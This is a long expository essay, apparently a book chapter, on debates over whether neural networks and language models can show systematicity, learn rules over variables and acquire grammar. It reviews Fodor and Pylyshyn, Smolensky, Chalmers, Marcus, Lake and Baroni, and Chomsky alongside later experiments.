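Paul Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist, agreed that symbols provide systematicity with almost no extra work and that designing networks to match them takes considerable ingenuity. His *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proposed a way to represent structured thoughts as patterns of activity.

The difficulty is recording who saw whom. Suppose that two numbers represent each name, with John as (1, 2) and Mary as (2, −1). If a network adds the two names, it gets (3, 1) whoever did the seeing. Smolensky's method first combines each name, the filler, with a role. Let the seer role be (1, 1) and the seen role be (1, −1). The network has one unit for each pairing of a number from the name with a number from the role, and the unit's activity is the product of the two. The network then adds the activities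 for the two names, unit by unit.

| Unit | John as seer | Mary as seen | "John saw Mary" | "Mary saw John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name number × first role number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First name number × second role number | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second name number × first role number | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second name number × second role number | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and the network can still recover the names. To find the seer in "John saw Mary", it multiplies the values of the first pair of units by the seer's numbers and adds the products, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. The second pair gives 1 + 3 = 4. Halving both results yields (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with the numbers for "seen" yield (2, −1), which is Mary. No unit stands for John alone, and the same four units can represent all four sentences of the small language above.

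In a 1990 paper, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John isn't really present in a pattern such as 3, −1, 1, 3. A written sentence contains the word *John*, which can affect what a reader does next, whereas the pattern only allows someone to calculate John from it. They also argued that Smolensky had shown too little. He could wire a network to represent aRb exactly when it represents bRa, but the architecture would equally let him wire one to represent aRb exactly when it represents "the last of the Mohicans". They wanted to know how systematicity could be a law, which a network that happens to be systematic doesn't explain.

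### Whether the argument proves too much

David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, thought the argument had a simpler problem. In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), he wrote that they first show that a network with one node for each concept cannot build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, then claim that spreading concepts over many nodes makes no difference. Every network represents concepts in one of these two ways, so if the argument works, it applies to all networks. But Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks that implement a symbolic system can build meanings from parts. The argument must therefore contain a mistake, and Chalmers located it in the step from single nodes to patterns over many nodes.

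He compared them to a scientist who claims to have proved that life cannot arise on any planet and, when someone mentions Earth, says she meant any other planet. Her proof didn't distinguish Earth from other planets, so a
change that exempts Earth might also exempt Mars. Similarly, a change to their argument that exempts symbolic implementations might also exempt Smolensky's network.

The charge is convincing against the claim that no network can represent structured thoughts, but weaker against the claim that networks cannot explain systematic thought. A defender can say that a network implementing a symbolic system is systematic because of the symbols, not because it is a network. Chalmers considered a similar reading, in which the argument targets every system whose representations lack literal parts, and answered that this assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove. *Connectionist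 Languages of Thought* (1991) maintains that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but not for the reasons Smolensky and Chalmers gave.

Chalmers (1993) also built networks to answer the objection that John must be literally present, and describes them in *Connectionism and compositionality*. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive, without unpacking it into words. Chalmers trained this network on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. All 50 came out right, as did all 50 in the reverse direction.

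The result shows that a network can use the structure in such a pattern without first extracting the words. But the demonstration was small. The second network was trained on more than half of the possible sentences, which Chalmers admitted was unrealistic as a model of learning, and the first network had already learned to encode all of them, including the test sentences.

Chalmers replied to the remaining demand, for a law, that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. In his view, a complete connectionist theory would need to identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and explain why minds acquire that property in normal development. He thought connectionists had done the first but not the second, because psychologists knew too little about development.

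He also argued that even if networks did end up implementing symbols, connectionism could still be a new theory of most of the mind. It could use the symbolic account just for combining meanings, which matters little for perception, memory or movement.

None of this ended the argument. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that designers or admirers had offered quite a number of networks as answers to the challenge, but finds it generally unclear whether the networks met it.

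### How systematicity became a test score

Accuracy is much easier to measure than to explain, and many researchers who build networks came to treat systematicity as a kind of accuracy. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines systematic generalization as the ability to combine known elements in new ways, where the new combinations are the same length as those in training. A machine that stored a list of all four sentences in the four-sentence language (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb) would pass any such test on that language.

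The best-known test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network reads a command in simple English and writes out the actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The roughly 20,000 commands combine a few verbs with words such as *twice*, *left* and *after*. Lake and Baroni tested encoder-decoders, the type of network that Kirov and Cotterell used for the past tense.

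When the test commands were chosen at random, the best network got more than 99 percent of them right. In another test, networks were trained on the command "jump" only by itself and on all the other verbs in combinations, then tested on combinations with "jump". Someone who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only about 1 percent of these commands right. When "turn left" was the command trained only by itself, however, networks scored about 90 percent, probably because the action of turning left occurs in the answers to many other commands. On commands that called for longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21 percent.

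Later networks solved the problem with "jump". In 2019 Lake trained a network on many versions of the task in which he shuffled the meanings of the verbs, so the network had to look them up in examples. It scored above 99 percent, but this training did little for longer commands. Denny Zhou and colleagues solved those as well in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). They showed a language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and build up the answer, and it got at least 99 percent right on every version of SCAN.

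The 2018 failure therefore showed a limit of certain networks and their training, not of networks in general. Zhou's result is also limited evidence about systematicity, because people supplied the method for breaking down the commands. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) takes a moderate view that fits these results. It accepts Smolensky's work as proof that networks can be systematic, and claims only that systematicity isn't straightforward for them, so we should expect some difficulty.

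### Learning grammars of colored discs

Lake and Baroni returned directly to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). Meta-learning means training a system on many small learning problems so that it becomes good at solving new ones. Each problem was a tiny invented language in which four words stood for discs of different colors and three others were instructions for arranging the discs.

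In one such language, *dax* might mean a red disc and *fep* a green one. If *blicket* means "three times", then *fep blicket* is green, green, green. If *kiki* means "surround", then *dax kiki fep* is red, green, red. In each problem, the network received worked examples and a new phrase, and had to produce the discs for that phrase. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on 100,000 of these problems, changing the words and their meanings from one to the next. After training, its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn a new language only from the examples in its input.

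The main test used languages with three instructions: "three times", "surround", and "after", which swaps what comes before it with what follows. One color word appeared only by itself in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN, and the test phrases combined it with the instructions.

Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people with no special training, who got about 81 percent of the answers right. A network that had also learned from typical human errors got about 82 percent right and made some of the same kinds of mistake. Another version, trained only on correct answers, was, in their words, "perfectly systematic". GPT-4 scored 58 percent. Lake and Baroni said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

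Unlike SCAN scores, their result could bear on that challenge. A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism and supply part of what Chalmers thought was missing, an account of how a network comes to be systematic. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that one could exist.

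### Two attempts to break the network

Woydt and colleagues argue that the training method isn't reliable. They first checked how new the test problems were. If we ignore which words carry which meanings, 179 of the 200 used a combination of instructions that had already occurred in training. The network might have remembered these combinations and needed only to work out what each word meant.

They then reran a trained network ten times on each test phrase. On the three worst languages, it got 41, 52 and 54 percent right. In the worst, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "three times", although the examples distinguished the two. Judging by the file they name, they did not test the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They may have tested the one that had also learned human errors, which would be expected to make some mistakes.

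Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the "perfectly systematic" version. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples and used Lake and Baroni's own code to generate 100 new test phrases, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 phrases right for every assignment, got 24 right for only some assignments, and never got the other 25 right.

One failure was very close to a phrase that Lake and Baroni had reported as a success. When green was the color that appeared only by itself in the examples, the network could interpret "green surround green after green three times", but it often failed when the first word was changed to red. It gave the correct answer, three greens followed by red, green, red, for 46 percent of the assignments. Changing the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised this to 64 percent. Some of the errors fit another way of grouping the words,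 but counting those as correct raises the scores only to 70 and 86 percent.

Accuracy also depended on the colors. With the examples in their original order, the network got this phrase right 62 percent of the time when the color that appeared alone was green, and 16 percent when it was yellow. A person who has learned what "surround" means can still apply it when the disc is yellow. The network's uneven performance is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a punctate mind.

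Goodale and Mascarenhas next tried languages slightly different from those in training, where every instruction had produced between two and eight discs. They replaced "three times" with other numbers. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or to "repeat" it once, which only requires leaving it alone. It failed even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. The failure at nine is perhaps unsurprising, because the network had never produced so long an answer. Another failure is harder to excuse. New networks trained without any instructions of length four could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although they had been trained on both shorter and longer instructions.

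No one has given these harder tests to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. That seems almost certain for repeating a disc once or four times, but less so for the longer phrases, since people missed about a fifth of the answers in the original test.

The experiments refute the claim that this network is perfectly systematic, and they show that the training method is fragile. They are much weaker evidence for Goodale and Mascarenhas's broader conclusion that current networks without special built-in structure do not behave systematically. Apart from the 58 percent figure for GPT-4, which they take from Lake and Baroni, their evidence comes from small transformers trained on a single artificial task. Woydt and colleagues are more open about what might work. They attribute the problem to requiring an answer in one step, and think that models that can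 check and correct their own guesses about the rules, as language models trained to reason do, may do better.

### Whether the goalposts moved

The two rebuttals object to different things. Woydt and colleagues mostly dispute the claims about the network's behaviour, although they also say that proof of systematicity requires either very thorough testing or a look at the network's internal representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute the claims about behaviour as well, but their first objection would stand even if the network had matched people exactly. They write that it would still be misleading to say the network had met the challenge, because Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should guarantee systematicity.

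This can look like moving the goalposts. For years, critics treated failures on tests such as SCAN as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, but when a network did well, its success was said not to matter. The 1988 paper is partly responsible for this impression, because it does make a claim about what networks can do. It says that connectionist architectures "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", and so cannot support an unlimited ability to understand sentences. Later readers have also taken the main argument to include a prediction about behaviour. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) summarizes half of the argument as the claim that core properties of networks prevent them from reproducing the behavioural signs of systematic thought, though it notes that the whole argument may be a single objection about explanation.

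Goodale and Mascarenhas's objection can also be read as a return to the original claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn said in 1988 that networks could implement symbolic systems, and Fodor and McLaughlin said in 1990 that showing systematicity to be possible missed the point. Like them, Goodale and Mascarenhas ask for an explanation of systematicity. On this reading, Lake and Baroni changed the question by responding with test scores.

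The second reading is more accurate for Fodor and his defenders, because they demanded an explanation early and kept demanding one when networks improved. The complaint about goalposts is fair against anyone who cites a network's failures in support of the 1988 argument but won't count its successes against it. Goodale and Mascarenhas come close to doing this. If a perfect score would not have met the challenge, then the 25 phrases that the network never got right do not strengthen the challenge either, and show only that Lake and Baroni were wrong about their network.

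Chalmers's two requirements are a reasonable start on what would count against the 1988 argument, but its defenders, like those of Pinker and Prince, could dismiss any success as an implementation of a symbolic system. Researchers can now check whether a network contains symbols, and Woydt and colleagues cite several studies that found small circuits in language models that act somewhat like symbolic operations. If ordinary training regularly produces such circuits, Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call them an implementation. But no designer would have put them there, and a theory of why training produces them would explain where the symbols come from, which the 1988 argument does not try to do.

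## The argument that networks cannot learn rules over variables

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had worked with Pinker on the past tense. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he argued that the networks then popular in psychology could not learn a rule such as "copy the input" and extend it to every new item, however many examples they received. An experiment could refute this claim, unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, which was about explanation.

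Marcus was concerned with rules that apply to every item of a given kind and produce a different output for each one. Copying is the simplest example, and adding *-ed* to a verb is another. These rules are a demanding test because each new item requires a new output, so a learner can't just pick from the outputs it already knows. People seem to apply such rules effortlessly. Anyone who reads "Dweezil loved himself" understands that Dweezil loved Dweezil, even if the name is new to them.

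### Why a network that copies 1110 fails on 1111

*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gives the shortest version of the main example. A learner sees that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then say what goes with 1111. The people Marcus asked answered 1111. A network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, trained only on strings that end in 0, generally answered 1110. Strings that end in 0 are even when read as binary numbers, so the network had learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones.

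The reason is how back-propagation changes weights. In a simplified network, the input units connect directly to the output units. If this network is trained on 1010, its first output unit should have an activity of 1. If the activity is only 0.6, the error signal is the gap times the activity times one minus the activity, or 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. Each weight into that unit then changes by the learning rate times the error signal times the activity of the input unit it comes from. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the first input unit rises by 0.5 × 0.096 × 1 = 0.048. The last input unit is off, so the weight from it changes by 0.5 × 0.096 × 0 = 0. Since the last digit is 0 in every training example, the weights from that unit never change from their random starting values.

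The last output unit has a separate problem because its target is always 0. If its activity is 0.6, the error signal is −0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, and the weights from the active input units fall by 0.072. Every training example pushes the unit further towards staying off. What the other three output units learn about copying can't help, because the equation for its weights doesn't include their targets or activity. Given 1111, the trained weights keep the last output unit off, and the only weight that might turn it on still has its random starting value.

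Marcus defined the training space as all the items whose features each appeared somewhere in training. The string 0110 is inside the space even if the network never saw it, but 1111 is outside if no training example had a 1 in the last place. Networks can often generalize inside the space. Marcus argued that they cannot extend a rule like copying outside it, and that hidden layers do not help because the network still has to learn the last step separately for each output unit. In his simulations with ten-digit binary strings, the network learned to copy all 1,024 strings when he trained it on all of them. When he left out the odd numbers, it failed on them whatever learning rate or number of hidden layers he chose.

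He argued that people guess differently from the network, not that the network's answer was a mistake. A learner that has never seen a 1 in the last place has good statistical grounds for expecting a 0.

More experience with the last digit did not solve the problem. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the strings, odd and even, and then trained it to reverse only the even ones. It could not reverse odd strings, although it had copied strings ending in 1 many times. By contrast, a person who learns that W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H will turn S O C into C O S at once.

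He found the same failure with words. Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, predicting the next word from the current one and a copy of its hidden units' previous activity, which serves as a memory. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", it could not complete "a blicket is a" with *blicket*. Depending on its random starting weights, it predicted *rose* or *tulip*, or did not predict any word strongly.

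This claim covers a class of networks and rests on the equations by which they learn, so it is much stronger than a diagnosis drawn from a few failures. Marcus did not extend it to all networks. He accepted that a network with one input unit, whose activity can be any number, and one output unit can copy every number if the weight between them is 1. But he said that the input unit was then a variable, its activity was the variable's current value, and the network carried out a symbolic rule.

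In 1998 he also made a bolder claim, that only a learner "innately endowed with machinery" for handling symbols can extend such rules to any item. The equations don't establish this, because they show only that one kind of learning fails. Another kind might still produce something like variables in a network that wasn't built with them.

### Seven-month-olds and new syllables

If the ability to extend a rule to any item is innate or appears very early, infants should have it. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus et al. (1999) played infants about two minutes of synthesized three-syllable "sentences". Half heard the pattern ABA, such as *ga ti ga*, and half heard ABB, such as *ga ti ti*. The test sentences, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*, used only new syllables. A light flashed beside the loudspeaker during each test sentence, and the researchers measured how long the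 infant looked at it.

Of the 16 infants, 15 looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard. The average was 9.0 seconds, compared with 6.3 when the sentence followed the pattern. The infants could not have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because they had never heard any of the test syllables.

A second experiment ruled out the possibility that the infants had instead learned a sequence of sounds, such as a voiced consonant (one made with the vocal cords vibrating, like *g*), then an unvoiced one, then another voiced one. The training syllables had only voiced consonants, while the test syllables had both kinds. Again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing the doubling. All 16 infants looked longer at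 the unfamiliar pattern.

A simple recurrent network could not tell the two kinds of test sentence apart. When the network had one unit for each syllable, every test syllable activated a unit with untrained weights. Giving the network a unit for each sound feature did not help in the second and third experiments, because the features that distinguished the test syllables had not varied in training. Marcus et al. concluded that infants learn rules with placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They attributed the problem to the network designs that were popular at the time, not to neural networks in general.

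In a later experiment, Marcus et al. (2007) played infants the same kinds of pattern as musical tones, instrument sounds and animal noises, and the infants did not learn the patterns from these sounds. They could recognize a pattern in them only if they had first heard it in speech. A rule with placeholders explains how infants carry a pattern over to new sounds, but it doesn't explain why they have to hear the pattern in speech first.

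### The replies of 1999

Within a year, researchers had proposed at least nine models of the infant results. Marcus reviewed them and found that each one either did not really reproduce the results or contained a variable after all.

Altmann and Dienes added a second hidden layer to Elman's network and froze some of its weights during the test. After training on ABA sentences, the network learned new ABA sentences faster than new ABB ones. Altmann and Dienes suggested that infants "may not be so different from statistical learning mechanisms after all". Marcus replied that the network relied on which syllable tended to come last. He and a colleague found a test in which infants looked longer at *fe wo wo* than at *fe wo fe*, the opposite of what the network predicted.

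Seidenberg and Elman trained a recurrent network to signal whether a syllable repeated an earlier one, and found that this training helped it with new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal came from a program that applied the rule "if x equals y, output 1". In his view, the rule was still part of the system because the researchers had put it in the teacher. Seidenberg and Elman answered that what mattered was understanding how the network behaves and why, "not Marcus' attempt to label it".

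Thomas Shultz built a network with one input unit for each position in the sentence, and represented each syllable with a different number. Marcus considered those units variables. Shultz and Bale (2006), in *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms*, maintained that a network of this type had no variables built in and had learned that the repeated words were nearly identical. It also handled words outside the range of its training.

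Other connectionists questioned the experiment. The syllables might have differed in loudness or some other property that nobody had controlled, so that infants learned "loud, soft, soft" instead of ABB. Or infants might notice whether a sound repeats the one before it, and could then learn the pattern of repetitions through ordinary statistical learning. Marcus et al. had anticipated the second point. They argued that to notice a repetition, a system has to store one item and compare the next with it, which most network models of language had no way to do.

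The two sides therefore disagreed about what a fair test would be. Marcus thought that a network that succeeded with the help of a comparison device or a unit for each position supported his view. His opponents thought that a network's designer could reasonably supply these, since infants might have them too. The two sides also could not agree on whether some of the models worked. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (Weyde and Kopparti, 2018) reports that one reply claimed a perfect score on only four test items, and that another group later failed to reproduce the result.

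Marcus was right that when a programmer builds a rule into the training signal, that rule needs an explanation. But his way of classifying the models made the claim about variables very hard to refute, because almost anything that compared two items could count as a variable. In 1998 he had proposed a better standard, which was to check whether a network's internal states correspond, step by step, to those of a plausible symbolic program. In 1999 hardly anyone applied it to a trained network.

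### Learning "same" and "different"

Twenty years later, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, confirmed the mathematical part of Marcus's argument and showed how to get around it. They proved that when each input unit stands for one item or property, the weights from an unused unit never change. A network that has seen a red square and a blue circle may handle a blue square, but in a network that has never seen a circle, the unit for "circle" is untrained.

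The problem disappears if each item is a list of random numbers, such as (0.3, −0.8) for one item and (−0.5, 0.1) for another. Every unit is then active for every item, so training adjusts all the weights, and a new item is a new combination of numbers on trained units. Geiger and colleagues used lists of this kind, either random or adjusted beforehand by training on invented properties. They never used a test item in training.

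Their first task was to judge whether two items were the same. A network with one hidden layer can do this for any pair, and they worked out weights by hand to prove it. If each item has two numbers, one hidden unit subtracts the first number of item two from the first number of item one, and another does the reverse. Two more do the same for the second numbers. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. For (3, 1) and (3, 1), all four units output zero. For (3, 1) and (2, 4), the outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 3, which add up to 4. The total is zero only when the items match, whatever the numbers are. Networks that learned their own weights through training came close to perfect accuracy after somewhat more than 1,000 examples.

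For the second task, Marcus's ABA pattern, the researchers used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that can keep or discard what it has read. They had it produce a list of numbers and took the item with the nearest list as its answer, because the usual design, with one output unit per word, would have brought back the problem of the untrained output unit. They trained it only on correct sequences, 380 in all, made from 20 items. It learned to continue the pattern with entirely new items, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats, whereas the infants had heard 48 sentences.

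The third task used two pairs of items, and the correct answer was "yes" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. David Premack had suggested in 1983 that this task might require a kind of abstraction that only language makes possible. A network with two hidden layers learned it after more than 20,000 examples. The researchers then combined three copies of a network trained only to compare single items, one for each pair and one to compare the two results. Without training on the new task, the combined network did better than chance, though it often missed the "yes" cases, and it was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. The researchers had arranged the copies by hand, so the network did not learn to break the problem into parts.

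Marcus's derivation still holds, because the researchers changed the inputs and outputs it depends on. But the results are strong evidence against his claim about innate machinery, since ordinary back-propagation produced the ability to compare items the network had never seen. Marcus had noted that many of the networks he criticized had one group of input units for the first item and another for the second. A defender could call these groups two variables, but they cannot be what the failing networks lacked. A defender could also be right that the memory in an LSTM is the sort of storage Marcus thought rules require, but other LSTMs with the same kind of memory have failed completely.

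### Failures that untrained weights do not explain

In 2018, Weyde and Kopparti trained several standard network designs, including those LSTMs, to classify patterns such as ABA and ABB. They used 12 letters, with one input unit for each. On letters kept out of training, accuracy was between 50 and 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. When the networks had to predict the last letter, every design scored 0 percent, mostly because the networks predicted only letters they had seen in training.

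Marcus's argument predicts all of this. But the researchers also ran a test in which every letter had occurred in training and only the sequences were new. For example, *ded* might be in the test and *ede* in training. Accuracy was still 50 percent, and untrained weights cannot explain that result.

A second study, *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (Kopparti and Weyde, 2019), tested whether networks could learn to tell if two strings of binary digits were equal. Standard networks scored close to 50 percent for strings of up to 100 digits. For ten-digit strings, training on 95 percent of the available pairs raised the score to at most 68 percent. Kopparti and Weyde then added units that compute the absolute difference between digits in the same position, and the best version scored 100 percent. In the solution that Geiger and colleagues worked out by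 hand, two hidden units together compute the same difference, so the standard networks could have represented a solution but did not learn one.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the negative results to inputs in which each unit stands for one thing. But their proof covers only units that stay off throughout training, and in these two tests the units had been on. The variety of the training examples may also matter. In Geiger and colleagues' first task, the network never saw the same pair twice, whereas a network that sees only 12 letters can get every training example right by memorizing. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because their LSTM learned the ABA pattern from only 20 items. The studies show that standard networks can learn equality but often don't, depending on seemingly minor choices about inputs and training.

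### What language models do with variables

Marcus's derivation applies to the outputs of a large language model but not to its inputs, which are lists of learned numbers. Each word or piece of a word has its own output score, so the model should be unable to produce a piece that never occurred in training. This limit rarely matters in practice, because a model reads and writes an invented word like *blicket* as a series of familiar pieces. A language model can also pick up a new pattern without changing its weights. Chatbot users often invent names and terms, and the models then use them correctly in new sentences.

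Part of the mechanism is well understood. Many transformers develop an induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. Given "a blicket is a", an induction head can match the last *a* to the first and copy *blicket*, the answer Elman's network could not produce. It works the same way for any word in that position, much as a rule with a variable does.

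Transformers learn induction heads during training rather than having them built in. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, describes work by Kawata and colleagues, who found that the diversity of the training data determines whether a transformer develops one. A transformer trained on varied data learns to retrieve by content, which carries over to new cases, while one trained on less varied data learns a shortcut based on position, which does not. Marcus had argued that no amount of further experience would help the networks of 1998, whereas the kind of experience can determine whether a transformer generalizes.

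Cacioli's own results are weaker evidence for the other side than they seem. He trained small transformers on sentences about invented objects, in which all objects with the same name had the same shape. The models always preferred the right shape for names they had learned but scored only 50 to 52 percent on new names, and he concluded that they had not learned the general principle that names go with shapes. But in the main test, the models had to match one of two shapes to a name that had never occurred in training. Nothing in the training data could settle that, so even a child who understood the principle would have had to guess. A fair test would show the learner one object with a new name, then ask which other objects share the name.

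Researchers have found other mechanisms that resemble symbolic ones, such as the one that Kim and Lee's models use to choose between *a* and *an*. Geiger and colleagues found trained networks that passed a test close to the standard Marcus proposed in 1998. In this test, the researcher writes a symbolic program, guesses which part of the network's activity corresponds to one of the program's variables, and replaces that activity with activity from a different input. If the network's answer changes just as the program's would, that part of the network plays the causal role of the variable.

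Whether such findings refute Marcus depends on which of his claims is at issue. His derivation about a class of networks stands. His view that extending a rule to any item requires something that works like a variable has gained support, because researchers keep finding such things inside successful networks. This is not proof, since they usually look for variables and may overlook other kinds of solution. The findings count most against his claim that the machinery must be innate. The best remaining defence of that claim is that engineers built attention into every transformer, and attention, which lets one position take in information from another, is already a general device for copying. But attention does not specify what to copy or when, and the networks that Geiger and colleagues trained learned equality and the ABA pattern without it.

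## The argument that grammar cannot be learned from strings of words

Marcus's claim that people are born with machinery for rules has an older counterpart in linguistics. Noam Chomsky and his followers have long held that children could not learn a grammar from the sentences they hear without innate knowledge of what grammars are like. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky made a related argument about what statistics can capture. He compared two sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would have to rule out both "on identical grounds".

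### From word counts to all statistical models

The conclusion is right for the simplest models. A bigram model counts how often each word follows another in a body of text, turns the counts into probabilities, and multiplies them to get the probability of a sentence. If *ideas* occurs 1,000 times in the text and *sleep* never follows it, that pair has a probability of 0/1,000 = 0, so the whole sentence does too. The reversed sentence also gets 0 because it contains pairs that never occur, such as *ideas green*.

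Counting pairs of word classes instead of pairs of words is a small change to the model, but it breaks the tie. The first sentence runs adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb, and all of those pairs are common in English. In the second, an adjective directly follows a noun, which is much less common. This model would fail on many other sentences because it still uses only adjacent words, but it is statistical and it ranks Chomsky's two sentences correctly. His example rules out models that treat every unseen pair of words as impossible, which is a narrower class than the one he named.

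Chomsky also made the more careful point that "grammatical" does not mean "probable", which has held up well. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

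Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, even though the nearest noun is singular. A model that counts word sequences would need sequences of at least five words to include both *keys* and the verb. In one set of such sentences, GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability in all of those with plural subjects and 79 percent of those with singular subjects. People produce the right verb in about 85 percent of such sentences.

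Newer models can even write sentences like Chomsky's. In an informal experiment, the psychologist Gary Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. GPT-5's sentences included "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". People found the two sets equally meaningless and could not tell which sentences GPT-5 had written.

Few people expected this. In 2011 Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could ever be much more powerful than bigram models. In 2015 Martin Everaert and colleagues, including Chomsky, argued that statistical methods without built-in formal structure could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" The networks of the time gave them some reason for confidence. One network, which its designers praised in 2011 as surprisingly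 good, produced the words "the wild pasteured with consistent street forests".

Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries, many of them hostile. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, set out the reasoning they think lies behind many of the objections:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations.
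2. Language models, like the old word-counting models, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterize such a system.
4. Therefore, language models do not model language in this sense.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that learns from strings may represent more than strings. Children learn language from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. The 1957 example concerned models that could store only which words occur together, and a network with hidden layers isn't limited to that.

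Working with probabilities is also compatible with structure. In one simple grammar, for example, a noun phrase is either *the* plus a noun, with probability 0.8, or two noun phrases joined by *near*, with probability 0.2. If we ignore the choice of nouns, "the dog" has a probability of 0.8, and "the dog near the cat" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. This grammar can put phrases inside phrases without limit.

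Futrell and Mahowald call the four-step argument the "String Statistics Strawman", which suggests that nobody quite makes it, but Johan Bolhuis and colleagues come close. In their commentary, they call language models "useless for linguistics" and contrast the models' "probabilistic nature" with the mind's ability to build hierarchical structures. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network has learned such structures, and word order in English questions has become a standard test.

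### Two rules for asking a question

Chomsky's other argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars, much as many curves pass through the same few points. Any learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Chomsky proposed that children have an innate Universal Grammar, specific to language and to humans, that limits the grammars they can consider.

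English yes-no questions show the problem. A child might notice that "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" and guess either of two rules. One goes by word order and moves the first *is* to the front. The other goes by structure and moves the *is* of the main clause.

| Statement | Move the first *is* | Move the *is* of the main clause |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is hungry. | Is the dog hungry? | Is the dog hungry? |
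| The dog is chasing a cat that is fast. | Is the dog chasing a cat that is fast? | Is the dog chasing a cat that is fast? |
| The dog that is barking is hungry. | Is the dog that barking is hungry? | Is the dog that is barking hungry? |

The rules give different results only for a statement like the last one, which has a clause inside its subject. Bolhuis and colleagues hold that children cannot learn rules based on linear order and can build the right structures without any relevant input.

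In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. The networks learned the word-order rule, as a believer in Universal Grammar would expect of a learner that lacks it. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but trained their networks as language models, which predict the words of a text one after another. These networks learned the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald attribute the different result to this training objective, which they consider more realistic.

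One likely reason is that a network that only converts statements into questions can succeed with a shortcut specific to that task. A network that also has to predict the statements must handle everything else in them, including which noun a verb agrees with. A grammar built from phrases accounts for all of this, so a learner that favors simple explanations has indirect evidence for the structural rule even if no single question requires it.

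Ahuja and colleagues found something similar with subject-verb agreement. They trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject, so there were no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The text fitted two rules equally well: agree with the subject, or agree with the nearest noun. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, the models preferred the verb that agreed with the subject.

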